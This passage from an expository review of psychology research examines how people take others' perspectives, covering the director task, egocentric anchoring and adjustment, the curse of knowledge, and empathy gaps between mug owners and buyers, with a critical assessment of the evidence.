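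Of the 21 followers, 16 said afterwards that they had suspected the director could see what was in the grey cell, and all 16 could give examples. Their eye movements fitted this account, as they had looked at the grey cell less and less during the first half, then more again in the second. Four others had noticed nothing odd and said that they had tried to ignore the grey cell. These four had missed the signs that the director knew more than they thought, even though ignoring the hidden object is, by the usual standard, ideal perspective-taking.

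Rubio-Fernández concludes that looking at a hidden object does not show that a listener has failed to consider the speaker. Her results support this, but the comparison included very few unsuspicious followers, and some of the others may have become suspicious only when the questionnaire asked whether the director could see into the grey cell. Her results do not explain why a listener would pick up the hidden candle. Her followers had no reason to choose the blue fish, since it did not fit the words "the orange fish", and they all clicked on the right object every time.

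Researchers can also test the attention explanation by keeping the same grid but replacing the director with a rule, such as never choosing an object in a slot with a backing. If the only difficulty is ignoring certain slots, people should make as many mistakes with the rule as with a director. *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules* (Samuel, Frohnwieser and colleagues, 2020) reports that people usually make more mistakes with a director, which suggests that keeping track of somebody's view adds difficulty. But in one of the studies it reviews, people responded faster with a director and were no less accurate.

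Santiesteban and colleagues replaced the director with a camera and found similar performance. They took this to mean that people do the task by working out where objects are in relation to the barriers, without considering anyone's thoughts. Rubio-Fernández objects that their "director" was only a picture of a person, so participants may have treated the picture and the camera alike because neither had any thoughts to consider.

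In their own experiments, Samuel, Frohnwieser and colleagues tested how people judge the way something looks, rather than whether someone can see it. People judged what colour a disc appeared through a blue filter. In the first experiment, it made no difference whether they judged how the disc looked to themselves or to an experimenter sitting opposite. In the second, people who could not see the filtered disc were biased towards its true colour, but this bias disappeared when they imagined how the disc looked to someone else. So thinking about another person does not always make people more egocentric, and may sometimes help them to set aside what they know.

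Samuel, Cole and Eacott (2022), in *It's Not You, It's Me*, suggest that the results vary because instructions do not control how people do the task. Some people who are given only a rule may imagine a person behind the grid, while some who are given a director may just check which objects are behind barriers. If so, the error rate in a director task combines errors from people using different methods, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of how well people read minds.

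But attention and mindreading may not be alternatives. To see the grid as the director does, a listener needs attention to stop her own view from guiding her hand. Ryskin and colleagues (2014) cite studies in which children with better self-control did better on tests of mindreading and at taking a partner's perspective in conversation. Lin, Keysar and Epley (2010) found that adults' performance in the director task also depends on their capacity for attention, and concluded that using mindreading takes effort. Rubio-Fernández replies that they tested only the director task, so the effort may come from that task's peculiar demands and not from mindreading in general.

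### Relying on speakers to be clear

The director task grew out of a 1970s game in which two people on opposite sides of a screen talked freely while arranging a set of drawings. According to Rubio-Fernández, the game's inventors reported that adults found it "trivially easy" and made almost no mistakes. In Keysar and colleagues' version, the director's key instructions came from a script.

Robert Hawkins and Noah Goodman argue in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (2016) that scripted instructions caused many of the listeners' mistakes. A real speaker who faces a grid with blocked slots knows that the listener can probably see things he can't, so he can guard against confusion by giving more detail, such as "the small candle in the second row". A listener who expects this detail can reasonably assume that "the small candle" is the one that best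 fits the words. Hawkins and Goodman found that scripted instructions were less informative than the ones speakers worded themselves and led to more mistakes.

Hawkins, Hyowon Gweon and Goodman developed the argument in *The Division of Labor in Communication* (2021). They assume that considering another person's view takes effort. Since the speaker and the listener both want the message to get through, each can do less of this work if the other does more. The paper extends the model of Heller, Parisien and Stevenson by letting the listener choose her own w. A higher w takes more effort but prevents more mistakes, so her best choice usually lies between 0 and 1, and it should be lower if she expects the speaker to be helpful.

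Two experiments supported this account. In the first, speakers gave more detailed descriptions when some slots in the grid were hidden from them than when none were, although they did not know what those slots contained. In the second, listeners whose director followed a script like Keysar's made fewer mistakes as the game went on. They seem to have noticed that he was less helpful than they had expected and started to take more account of what he could see. Listeners who were unable to take his view could not have adjusted in this way.

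Keysar and colleagues had already made part of this argument in 2000. They pointed out that an egocentric interpretation takes little effort, that speakers usually adapt their words to the listener, and that either person can correct a misunderstanding. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman add evidence that people adjust their effort to suit their partner. But a sensible habit can still produce a wrong answer. The listener who moves the smallest candle has enough information to work out, with a moment's thought, that the director cannot mean it. Like the Brown students who projected too far, she relies on a shortcut that often works and does not check whether it suits the case.

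### American and Chinese listeners

If people can adjust how much weight they give to a speaker's view, their upbringing might affect that weight. Shali Wu and Boaz Keysar (2007) compared native Mandarin speakers from China with Americans in the director task, testing each group in its own language. They expected the Chinese listeners to do better because, according to an influential theory in cultural psychology, people from East Asia define themselves more by their relationships and so pay more attention to what others know and need.

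Live Science's *Study: Americans Don't Understand Others* reports that each group had 20 people. When the director could see only one of two blocks, most of the Americans were unsure which to move, while most of the Chinese listeners knew at once which one he meant.

Wu, Barr and colleagues (2013), in *How culture influences perspective taking*, examined when this difference arises. The hidden object distracted Chinese and American listeners equally in the first moments after the instruction. The Chinese listeners did better because they then corrected themselves more effectively. This finding fits the theory that listeners start from their own view and then adjust, since the groups differed only in how well they adjusted. It does not prove the theory, because listeners who gave some weight to both views from the start would also look at the hidden object early on.

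Another experiment suggests that the cultural difference, if it exists, is not fixed. The American Scholar describes a study that exposed participants to reminders of American culture, Chinese culture or neither before they did the director task. In the American group, 45% reached for an object the director could not see, compared with 5% in the other two groups. The study needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because the difference is large for such a brief reminder and many experiments on similarly subtle cues have failed when other laboratories repeated them.

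Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Perspective-taking across cultures*, tested Taiwanese and British adults on two tasks, one about what another person could see and one about following that person's instructions. They also looked for the opposite of an egocentric bias, in which another person's view interferes with one's own, because the theory implies that people from East Asia should put others first. The main result, given in the subtitle, was "shared biases in Taiwanese and British adults". Wu and Keysar tested people from different countries, so this result may not directly contradict their 2007 finding, but it makes generalising from those 40 people to all East Asian and Western listeners risky.

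## Starting from oneself and adjusting

Eye-movement studies have not settled whether people begin with their own view and correct it or weigh two views from the start, partly because the process takes only a few seconds. In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) looked for this correction in more deliberate judgements, such as how a friend will take a voicemail or how many people can tell two colas apart. Other psychologists had used "anchoring and adjustment" loosely to describe egocentric bias, but Epley and colleagues meant it as a literal series of steps and ran five studies to look for direct evidence of them.

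### A procedure that stops too soon

According to the model, a person who wants to judge how something seems to somebody else does the following:

1. She starts with how it seems to her.
2. If she has reason to think that the other person sees it differently, she moves some distance away from her own view.
3. She asks whether the new value is a plausible estimate of the other person's view.
4. If it is not, she moves further and asks again. She stops at the first value that seems plausible.

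The stopping rule causes the bias. Someone who is unsure of the answer finds a range of values plausible, and she stops at the edge nearest her starting point because she reaches it first.

Suppose a woman knows that a voicemail is sarcastic and wants to estimate how many of 100 strangers would hear the sarcasm. Any number from 20 to 60 would seem plausible to her. She starts at 100, moves down in steps of ten, rejects 90, 80 and 70, and stops at 60. A man who believes the same message is sincere starts at 0, rejects 10 and stops at 20. They agree about which values are plausible, but their estimates are 40 points apart. If both had continued to the middle of the range, they would have said 40.

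The size of the bias therefore depends on how unsure people are. If the man and woman had found only values between 35 and 45 plausible, they would both have stopped at 40. It also depends on how easily they are satisfied. Being in a hurry should make people accept a value sooner and so increase the bias, while a reward for accuracy should make them adjust for longer and so reduce it.

Epley and colleagues expect people to use this procedure mainly when their own view comes readily to mind and they have to infer the other person's. A woman who already knows what her husband thinks has nothing to infer. A logger who wonders what environmentalists think may never consult his own opinion, because it seems irrelevant.

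Some people say they take steps like these. In an earlier experiment by Gilovich and two colleagues, students put on a T-shirt with an embarrassing picture of a singer, such as Vanilla Ice, and estimated how many people in a room could identify the singer. Of these students, 73% said they had considered another number before answering, and 72% of those said the other number was higher. So about 53% of all the wearers described moving down from a higher number, which fits the model, but nearly half did not.

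### Voicemails that might be sarcastic

In Study 1, 70 students at the University of Chicago read twelve stories about a man named Tom. In one, Tom goes to see a comedian whom a friend has recommended. Half the students read that Tom laughed until his stomach hurt, and the other half read that he found the comedian arrogant and tedious. Both groups then heard the same recording, in a fairly flat voice, of a voicemail Tom left for another friend, Steve, who knew nothing about Tom's evening: "you have to see him yourself to believe how hilarious he really is".

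Thirty of the students said whether Tom meant his messages sarcastically, and the other 40 said whether the friends who received them would take them as sarcastic. Epley and colleagues scored "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0 and "no" as −1.

| What students judged | After a bad experience | After a good experience | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Tom meant | 0.61 | −0.52 | 1.13 |
| How his friend would take it | 0.34 | −0.27 | 0.61 |

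The friend hears the same message either way, so the difference in the bottom row should be zero. It was 54% as large as the difference in the top row, so students removed slightly less than half of the effect of what they knew. This corresponds to w = 0.54 in the weighted-average formula for the curse of knowledge. Students also thought Tom's friends would understand him best in the stories where the students themselves found his meaning clearest.

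Some students may have ignored what they knew while others assumed that the friend knew it too, so an average of 54% does not show that each student went about halfway. Students who simply gave some weight to each point of view would have produced the same pattern, so it does not show that anyone adjusted in steps either.

Study 2 looked for the steps by measuring and limiting response time. Another 96 students read the same stories and answered yes or no to whether the listener would hear sarcasm. Half were told to think carefully and take as long as they liked. The others had to answer as soon as they could after a beep, with a limit of three seconds.

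The hurried students expected the listener to hear sarcasm 66% of the time when they knew that Tom's experience had been bad, and 28% of the time when they knew it had been good. Among unhurried students, the figures were 50% and 45%. The gap was 38 points for the hurried students and 5 points for the unhurried students, and the 5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Time had a large effect, but the unhurried result does not fit easily with a theory in which people usually adjust too little. Epley and colleagues suggest that telling these students to take their time made them adjust further than people normally would. The result is also imprecise, because with only 48 unhurried students, the data are compatible with a real bias of up to about 15 points.

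The hurried students took 0.82 seconds on average to say that the listener would interpret a message as they did, and 1.01 seconds to say that he would interpret it differently. The model predicts this delay because the second answer takes more steps to reach. However, people who weigh two views at once might also be slower when the views conflict. The students seem to have used only about a third of their three seconds, so the instruction to be quick probably mattered more than the deadline.

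### Two colas and a song played backwards

If time reduces the bias because people think for longer, a reward for accuracy should reduce it too. Study 3 tested this with 61 students at the University of British Columbia. They tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and about 80% believed they could taste the difference. They then estimated what percentage of people could identify the drinks without being told. Half of the students were competing for a $50 gift certificate for the most accurate estimate. Their average estimate was 54.4%, compared with 64.8% among the others. In an earlier test, 32 people tasted the drinks without labels, and half identified them correctly.

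The prize clearly changed the estimates. Students who wanted it may have taken more steps away from their own experience, or some of them may simply have remembered that people who guess which cola is which are right half the time. Given that rate, an estimate of 64.8% implies that about 30% of people can taste the difference and the rest guess, while 54.4% implies that only about 9% can taste it.

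Loewenstein and colleagues found large overestimates among students who already knew the answer to a video clip, even though prizes were offered. This may be because thinking for longer helps only if it turns up something new. Thinking harder about colas may lead a student to consider the role of guessing, but a student who already knows where the helicopter's shadow is has little more to discover.

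In Study 4, Epley and colleagues tried to change how readily people accept a value without giving them any reason to think harder. They used part of the Queen song "Another One Bites the Dust", which some listeners say contains the words "It's fun to smoke marijuana" when played backwards. They told about half of their 53 students at Cornell University what to listen for. Of these, 88% heard the phrase, while none of the others did. All the students then estimated how many of 100 uninformed students would hear it. On the pretext of testing headphones, the researchers had some students nod and others shake their heads as they answered.

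Earlier research had suggested that nodding makes people more likely to accept a thought and shaking makes them more likely to reject it. If so, nodders should stop adjusting sooner. Students who had heard the phrase would start from a high number, so nodding should raise their estimates. Students who had not heard it would start near zero, so nodding should lower theirs. The averages followed this pattern:

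- Students who knew what to listen for estimated 55% when nodding and 44% when shaking their heads.
- Students who did not know estimated 16% when nodding and 28% when shaking their heads.

The design is clever, because a general tendency to say larger numbers while nodding would have raised both estimates. But each group had only about 13 students. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, and the contrast between them was only narrowly significant. Psychologists have also become wary of experiments in which a small bodily movement is meant to change a judgement, because some well-known examples failed when other researchers repeated them with more people. Study 4 therefore adds little support to the model.

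### Answers at the edge of the plausible range

Studies 1 to 4 concern whether people adjust, and Study 5 tested why they stop where they do. In Study 5, 78 Harvard University students read ten stories in which Tom sent an ambiguous email. Some estimated how many of 100 readers would take the email as sincere. Others gave the lowest and highest numbers they found plausible. About half of each group had three seconds to answer.

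| What students knew | Best estimate | Lowest plausible | Highest plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad experience, no time limit | 60.8% | 59.3% | 73.2% |
| Good experience, no time limit | 78.1% | 64.1% | 78.3% |
| Bad experience, three seconds | 44.3% | 58.6% | 73.1% |
| Good experience, three seconds | 83.1% | 65.0% | 78.2% |

Students without a time limit gave estimates at the edge of the plausible range nearest to their own interpretation. Those who knew Tom was being sarcastic gave estimates close to the lowest plausible figure for sincerity, and those who knew he was sincere gave estimates close to the highest. The two groups' plausible ranges were similar, with midpoints of 66% and 71%. If the students had chosen the midpoints, the gap between their estimates would have been about 5 points instead of 17.

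Epley and colleagues use this result to argue against the view that people just give too much weight to what they know. If that view were right, the weight should affect the lowest and highest plausible values in the same way as the best estimate, so the best estimate would fall near the middle of the range, not at one end.

The hurried students complicate this otherwise good argument. When they knew that Tom was being sarcastic, their average estimate was 14 points below the lowest value that other hurried students found plausible. If people adjust until they reach a plausible value, these students should have adjusted further. Epley and colleagues reply that hurry makes people accept values they would otherwise reject. They also suggest that hurry had no effect on the ranges because people produce a range by a different process, which does not start from their own view.

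If that is right, the ranges may not measure what the other students found plausible as they adjusted, and the close match in the first two rows could be partly luck. Because different students gave the estimates and the ranges, nobody can check whether an individual's estimate fell at the edge of her own range. Epley and colleagues separated the tasks to stop one answer from influencing the other. Asking for a lowest and highest value may also make people consider both ways of reading the email, which they might not do when giving only one number. Their own knowledge would then have less weight in the ranges than in the estimates, and a weighted average could explain the results after all.

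### Contamination by what one knows

Dale Barr proposes instead that a person's knowledge contaminates her judgement and that she then corrects for it too little. On this view, the woman who knows that Tom hated the comedian takes his message as sarcastic before she thinks about his friend. She may realise that her knowledge has influenced her, but she can't tell by how much, so she doesn't know how much to correct. This account doesn't require her to try out a series of values.

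The two accounts differ on whether people's knowledge affects which values they find plausible. In the simplest version of anchoring and adjustment, it affects only where they start. If knowledge contaminates judgement, it should distort the plausible range too. In Study 5 it did, by about 5 points in the expected direction. Fischhoff's work on hindsight also suggests contamination, since students who had read how the war in Nepal ended also rated the other facts about it differently. But the final estimates in Study 5 moved much more than the ranges, so contamination of the ranges explains only part of the bias.

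Some evidence that Epley and colleagues cite for their own model fits contamination equally well. People whose heads are tilted judge a straight line to be tilted if they are distracted, but otherwise allow for the angle of their heads. This suggests that correcting a first impression takes attention, but not that people consider one angle after another until they find a plausible one.

If the problem is how the message sounds, a reminder that the friend knows less should not help much. Debby Damen and three colleagues tested such reminders in *Can the curse of knowing be lifted?* (2020), which also repeated Study 1 with Dutch students. On a seven-point scale from sincere to sarcastic, knowing about Tom's experience shifted students' interpretations of his messages by 3.3 points and their predictions of his friends' interpretations by 0.9. The second shift was about 28% as large as the first,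 compared with 54% in the original study. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Damen's team chose recordings that sounded ambiguous to uninformed listeners and offered more than three possible answers. But the basic finding was the same in a larger sample and another language, and a related experiment found a similar bias among more than 200 employees of a Dutch banking group.

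Another 53 students had to answer two questions before each prediction, such as whether Tom's friend Eileen knew what had happened at his dance class. If they got an answer wrong, the computer corrected them. They averaged about 22 right answers out of 24, but their predictions were as biased as those of students who had received no reminder. Even though they knew that Eileen had not heard about the class, they thought she was more likely to hear sarcasm when they themselves knew that Tom had hated it.

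This result supports contamination, but anchoring and adjustment can also explain it. Reminding people that Eileen knows less gives them a reason to move away from their own interpretation, which most of them presumably had already, but no information about how far to move. To separate the two accounts, an experiment would have to change how uncertain people are about the listener without changing their own interpretation. The stopping rule implies that greater uncertainty should increase the bias, while contamination gives no particular reason to expect this.

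### Similar people, different people and friends

Daniel Ames argued in 2004 that people project their own thoughts onto someone who seems similar to them and rely on stereotypes to judge someone who seems different. The logger who consults his idea of environmentalists is relying on a stereotype. Errors from stereotyping need not be egocentric. According to studies that Epley and colleagues cite, people on opposite sides of a dispute tend to overestimate how much they disagree, whereas adjusting too little from their own views would lead them to underestimate it.

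Researchers can use response times to test whether people start from themselves even when they judge someone different. Suppose a woman rates her own liking for winter sports at 80 out of 100. If she starts there and adjusts in steps, she should take longer to rate someone else's liking at 40 than at 70. Tamir and Mitchell (2013), in *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences*, consistently found that people took longer the further their judgement of someone was from their own position, but only when they were judging people similar to themselves.

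If people always started from themselves, they would make some of their longest adjustments for people unlike them, so response time should have increased with distance there too. The absence of this relationship suggests that they judge dissimilar people in another way, as Ames proposed. For similar people, the steady increase is better evidence of step-by-step adjustment than the single delay in Study 2, but it is still indirect. People may also be slower to attribute an opinion far from their own because they are less sure of it.

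Epley and colleagues expected people to adjust from themselves less often when judging friends and family, but later research makes this less clear. Wang, Simpson and Todd tested it in eight experiments on judgments of people whom participants already knew (*Egocentric anchoring-and-adjustment underlies social inferences about known others varying in similarity and familiarity*, 2023). They concluded that people adjust from themselves in these cases too, including for some acquaintances who are less similar or less familiar. When people know someone well, they may therefore still start from themselves but adjust more accurately.

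People can also start from somebody other than themselves. A woman choosing a present for her teenage nephew might think first of what her son would like, because he resembles the nephew more than she does. *We Readily Anchor Upon Others* reports that people can adjust from what they know about someone close to them, but that starting from themselves is easier. If so, people may usually start from themselves mainly because it is most convenient. That would fit Engelmann and Strobel's view that people lean on their own choice when they overlook better evidence.

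### Stopping early to save effort

Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues accept that people adjust too little, but argue that this can be a sensible use of limited time. Each adjustment brings the estimate closer to the truth, but by less than the one before, so the best place to stop is short of the truth, when further improvement is no longer worth the effort.

Suppose someone's first guess is 40 points from the truth and each adjustment halves the remaining error. The first four adjustments remove 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points. If an adjustment is worth the effort to her only when it removes more than 4 points, she should make three and accept an error of 5. If she is in a hurry and the threshold doubles to 8 points, she should make two and accept an error of 10. If a prize doubles the value of accuracy, the threshold falls from 4 points to 2, so she should make four and accept an error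 of 2.5.

So this theory also predicts that hurry will increase the bias and that a reward will reduce it, as in Studies 2 and 3. In the model of Epley and colleagues, people stop adjusting because a value seems good enough, while in this theory they stop because going further isn't worthwhile. In practice the two are hard to separate, since Epley and colleagues also say that people demand more of an estimate when they are motivated to be accurate. The main disagreement is over whether to call the remaining bias a failing. Someone who guesses how a stranger will take a joke loses little by being a few points out, but if she is about to send the joke to her whole company, it may be worth adjusting further.

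More time does not always lead to a better estimate, because people can adjust too far. *Ideological Differences in Anchoring and Adjustment During Social Inferences* reports two studies in which liberals and conservatives judged how similar they were to others on their own political side. Under time pressure, both groups assumed the same degree of similarity. With more time, liberals assumed less similarity than conservatives. This fits the idea that both groups start from themselves and liberals then adjust further, but it does not show that liberals ended up closer to the truth.

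*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested the basic claim that people's estimates stay closer to an anchor when they have less time to move away from it. Four studies with 898 people found no such effect, and the researchers recommend discarding the model in its current form. They still think some theory of adjustment is the most promising way to explain anchoring.

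Their anchors were more or less random numbers that people considered before making an estimate. Epley and colleagues had already argued that such numbers work differently from a starting point that people supply themselves. For instance, most Americans don't know when George Washington became president, but they can start from 1776, realise that this is too early, and move to a later year. Someone who has just seen a random number has no comparable reason to start from it and adjust. A person's own view of a voicemail is more like a starting point they supply themselves, so the new studies do not directly contradict the results on perspective taking.

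But they do make those results less secure. Röseler and colleagues also cite a 2022 attempt to repeat Epley and Gilovich's earlier work on anchoring, in which it made no difference whether people were distracted, were warned about the bias, or generally enjoyed thinking hard. The effect of hurry on predictions about other people appeared clearly in both Study 2 and Study 5, but the same team ran both studies, each with fewer than 100 students. A large repetition of Study 2 by other researchers would show whether time matters as much as it seemed to in 2004.

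### Telling people how the listener took it

Reminders did not reduce the bias, so Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2021), in *Lifting the curse of knowing*, tried feedback. In Experiment 1, 142 Dutch students predicted how Tom's friends would take his voicemails, on a scale from 1 (definitely sincere) to 7 (definitely sarcastic). After each prediction, they read a piece of information that depended on their group, then predicted the same friend's interpretation again. One group read how accurate their first answer had been. A second group read what the friend did next. Eileen, for example, cycled home planning to look for her dancing shoes because she could hardly wait to join Tom's class. The third group read about Eileen's dinner, which told them nothing about how she had taken the message.

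The first two columns of figures in the table are for stories in which students knew that Tom was being sarcastic. The last column shows how much more sarcasm they expected the friend to hear in those stories than in the stories where they knew Tom was sincere. This difference would be zero for an unbiased student.

| What students read after the first prediction | First prediction | Second prediction | Remaining bias |
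|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 4.34 | 3.84 | 0.64 |
| How accurate they had been | 2.68 | 1.80 | 0.42 |
| What the friend did next | 3.91 | 1.58 | 0.00 |

Both kinds of feedback brought the second prediction much closer to 1, which Damen and colleagues counted as correct because, they reasoned, the friends had no cause to suspect sarcasm. But uninformed listeners who rated the same recordings for the 2020 study gave an average of about 3.5, close to the middle of the scale. A student who learned to answer 1 every time had therefore learned what the experimenters counted as correct, but not necessarily how a real listener would hear Tom.

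This explains why students who read about their accuracy could improve so much and remain biased. They lowered their ratings for all the stories, including those in which Tom was sincere, without learning to set aside what they knew. They still expected the friend to hear more sarcasm when they knew Tom was being sarcastic. Their first predictions were also lower than the other groups' because they carried the lesson from one story to the next.

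Students who read what the friend did next showed no bias in their second predictions. Nor did students in Experiment 2, who made only one prediction for each story, after reading about the friend's reaction. But someone who reads that Eileen is looking for her dancing shoes no longer has to work out how she took the message. The benefit also did not clearly carry over to first predictions, on which students who read about the reactions did not differ reliably from those who had read nothing relevant, even though they had seen one friend after another take Tom at his word.

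Outside a laboratory, people may misread such reactions. Epley and colleagues suggest that people who have already tried to allow for someone else's point of view will blame that person for any remaining difference. A teacher who has simplified an explanation but finds that the class still doesn't follow may conclude that the students are lazy, when she has not simplified it enough. Epley and colleagues did not test this idea, but it would help to explain why teachers don't always become clearer after years of seeing puzzled students.

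## Predicting owners, thirsty people and members of other groups

Steve, who receives Tom's voicemail, doesn't know what sort of evening Tom had. If someone told him, he would presumably hear the message as Tom meant it. But people who share all the facts can still respond differently. A man who has just eaten and a man who has missed two meals can read the same menu and want very different amounts of food. An empathy gap is the error people make when they predict how they or someone else would respond in an emotional, bodily or ownership state that they are not in at the time. Ownership is the easiest of these states to study, because an experimenter can create it by handing somebody a mug and can measure its effect in dollars.

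### The price of a coffee mug

People usually want more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. Economists call this the endowment effect and often explain it by saying that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, tested whether owners and buyers anticipate this effect in each other.

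In Study 1, the experimenter divided 61 Cornell students at random into owners, who each received a travel mug to keep, and buyers, who received nothing. For each price on a list from $0 to $10, owners said whether they would sell and buyers said whether they would buy. The experimenter would pick one price at random and honour everyone's answer to it, so nobody could gain by misstating the mug's value to them. Each owner also estimated the most that the average buyer would pay, and each buyer estimated the least that the average owner would accept. Study 2 repeated this with 43 other students.

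| | Owners' lowest selling price | Buyers' estimate of it | Buyers' highest purchase price | Owners' estimate of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | $5.40 | $4.06 | $1.56 | $2.93 |
| Study 2 | $6.37 | $4.39 | $1.85 | $3.93 |

Mug owners and buyers both expected owners to ask for more than buyers would pay, but they underestimated the difference. In Study 1 the actual difference was $3.84, while owners expected $2.47 and buyers $2.50, about two thirds of it. In Study 2 they expected a little over half the actual difference. Owners overestimated what buyers would pay and buyers underestimated what owners would ask, so general ignorance of what mugs are worth cannot explain the errors.

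Students who valued the mug more than others in their own role also guessed higher prices for the other role. This may be sensible by Dawes's argument, since a buyer who finds that she would pay $3 has learned something about how much students like the mug. But the argument doesn't justify the errors students made in predicting the other role. Mugs were assigned at random, so the extra value an owner puts on hers is evidence of how owning a mug affects people, not how much buyers like mugs.

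Neither being paid for accuracy nor having studied the endowment effect clearly improved students' estimates. In Study 2, half the students could win $2 for an estimate within 50 cents of the truth. Their estimates erred toward their own price by an average of $1.87, compared with $2.28 for the others, but there were too few students to detect a modest improvement. Whether students stated their own price before or after estimating the other role's also made no reliable difference, so they were not just adjusting from a number they had already written down. In Study 1, 28 of the students had studied the endowment effect in class, including an earlier mug experiment that was the model for this one. They did no better than the rest, although Van Boven and colleagues did not check how much they remembered.

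### Agents who offered too little

In Study 3, 26 students acted as agents for an imaginary buyer who had given them $10 to buy a mug. Each agent made a single offer to one owner. If the offer was at least as high as the owner's lowest price, the agent kept what was left of the $10. Otherwise the agent got nothing.

The agents offered $4.92 on average, but the owners wanted $6.83, which was more than the $5.95 the campus shop charged for the same mug. (The experimenters had not told anyone the shop's price.) Only 19% of the offers succeeded, and the agents earned an average of 75 cents. If they had all offered $6.50, 62% of the offers would have succeeded and the agents would have earned $2.15 on average.

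Study 4 used a different mug and produced a similar result. Agents offered $6.19, owners wanted $7.38, and a quarter of the offers succeeded. Before making an offer, about half the agents imagined owning a mug and stated the lowest price they would accept for it. This follows the advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes, but it did not help. They named an average of $5.45, nearly $2 less than real owners wanted, and their offers were no higher than those of the other agents.

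When a deal failed, Van Boven and colleagues asked both sides to rate possible explanations for the other person's behaviour on a scale from 1 to 7. Greed averaged 5.34, while a plain description of the endowment effect averaged 4.17. In Study 3, one agent was so angry when her offer failed that she swore at the owners. But the roles were assigned at random, so there is no reason to think the owners were greedier people than the agents. Ross and colleagues had found that people tend to see choices unlike their own as signs of character, and here that tendency led participants to attribute the effect of being given a mug to a stranger's greed.

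Study 5 counts against the explanation that agents made low offers as a gamble, accepting a small chance of a larger profit. All 54 students in the study were agents, but 29 of them first received a mug to keep. These students said they would want $5.91 to sell a mug if they were owners, compared with $5.06 among those without one. They also offered more, $6.24 compared with $5.36. If agents had been gambling, those with a mug should, if anything, have felt freer to risk a low offer.

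Van Boven and colleagues conclude that owning a mug helped the agents imagine selling one, and that this made them offer more. But agents with a mug predicted that the owner they were dealing with would want $5.35, compared with $4.90 among agents without one, and that difference could be due to chance. So the gift clearly changed what agents offered and what they expected of themselves, but it is less clear that it changed what they expected of owners. Some agents may have offered more because they felt generous after receiving a present.

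In another experiment by the same team, practice helped agents only briefly. They made offers to five owners in turn and learned each owner's lowest price afterwards. By the fifth round, their offers were almost as high as the owners' prices. When a new product replaced the first, their offers fell back to where they had started. They had learned that owners wanted a lot for that product without learning that people want a lot for whatever they own.

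### Misjudging oneself first

Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Changing Places*, explain such errors with a two-part account of how people predict the reactions of someone in a different emotional state. They use "emotional" broadly, to include hunger, pain and the reluctance to lose a possession. People first predict how they themselves would react in that state, then adjust for any differences they see between themselves and the other person.

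Most research on self-projection concerns the adjustment, specifically whether people overestimate how similar others are to them. Under the two-part account, someone could judge this similarity perfectly and still mispredict others because she has misjudged herself. An agent who would want $7 for her own mug, but thinks she would want $5, will offer too little to an owner exactly like her.

*Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, a working paper by Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), describes direct evidence that people misjudge themselves in this way. Fourteen students at Carnegie Mellon University saw a mug and predicted the price they would want for it once they owned it. They predicted $3.73 on average, but wanted $5.40 after they received the mugs. Among 22 students at the University of Pittsburgh, the average predicted price was $3.27 and the actual average was $4.56.

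Van Boven and Loewenstein tested the account on thirst in 2003. They approached people at a campus gym either just before or just after at least 20 minutes of vigorous exercise, and offered them a bottle of water for filling in a short survey. The survey described three hikers lost in the Colorado woods without food or water. People said whether hunger or thirst would be more unpleasant for the hikers, and for themselves in the hikers' place. They also said which the hikers would regret more, not bringing water or not bringing food.

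| | Thirst worse for the hikers | Thirst worse for oneself | Hikers would regret lack of water more | Oneself would regret lack of water more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before exercise | 57% | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| After exercise | 88% | 92% | 82% | 88% |

The people who had exercised were thirstier, and they predicted more thirst for the hikers and for themselves. Their predictions about themselves statistically accounted for the effect of exercise on their predictions about the hikers. The two-part account implies this result, but people answered both sets of questions on the same survey and may have wanted their answers to match. The experiment also can't show whose predictions were more accurate, because nobody measured how real hikers without water feel. The thirsty people may even have been more accurate.

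Van Boven and colleagues also report a 2005 experiment in which the predictions had a correct answer. The experimenters offered some people $5 to dance to Rick James's song "Super Freak" in front of a large audience. Others in the same room only imagined receiving the offer. Both groups also predicted whether a randomly chosen person with a real offer would accept it.

| | Would dance | Predicted that the other person would |
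|---|---|---|
| Had a real offer | 8% | 31% |
| Imagined the offer | 31% | 36% |

Only 8% of people with a real offer agreed to dance, so both groups' predictions were much too high. People who imagined the offer overestimated their own willingness to dance by 23 percentage points, then added another 5 because they thought others would be bolder. People with a real offer had to decide on the spot, so they could not misjudge themselves in this way. Their whole error came from assuming that others would be less embarrassed than they were. They said they would need $53 to dance, but thought the other person would do it for $19. If they had assumed that the other person would choose as they had, their predictions would have matched the real rate. As in Hoch's work on attitudes, people would have predicted better by projecting more.

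In another experiment, Van Boven and colleagues assigned 76 students to be owners or buyers of a chocolate bar or a highlighter pen. This time the students predicted both the other role's price and what their own price would be in that role. Buyers of chocolate thought that they would want $1.13 if they owned it, and that owners would want $1.11. Owners actually wanted $2.52, so nearly all of the buyers' error could have come from misjudging themselves. Owners of chocolate thought that they would pay $1.70 as buyers, and that buyers would pay $2.23, but buyers would pay only $1.06. Misjudging themselves explains at most 64 cents of the owners' $1.17 error. They also seem to have thought that other people would pay more for chocolate than they themselves would, and the two-part account does not explain why.

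Having experienced a state does not always prevent an empathy gap. In one study, people copied out a mildly funny joke either once or five times. Those who copied it five times found it less amusing and expected strangers hearing it for the first time to find it less amusing too. They had first read the joke only minutes earlier, but they judged the strangers' reaction by how stale it now seemed to them.

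### A formula for projected tastes

In the version of their paper published in 2003, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin express the error as a formula. They call it projection bias, and apply it to the way people predict their own future tastes. Let u(c, s) be how much a person enjoys consuming c when she is in state s. If she is now in state s′ and wants to predict how much she will enjoy c in state s, her prediction is:

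(1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

The first term contains her true enjoyment in the future state, and the second contains the enjoyment she would have in her present state. She predicts correctly if α is 0 and assumes her tastes won't change if α is 1. The formula has the same form as the one for the curse of knowledge, with her present tastes in place of her knowledge.

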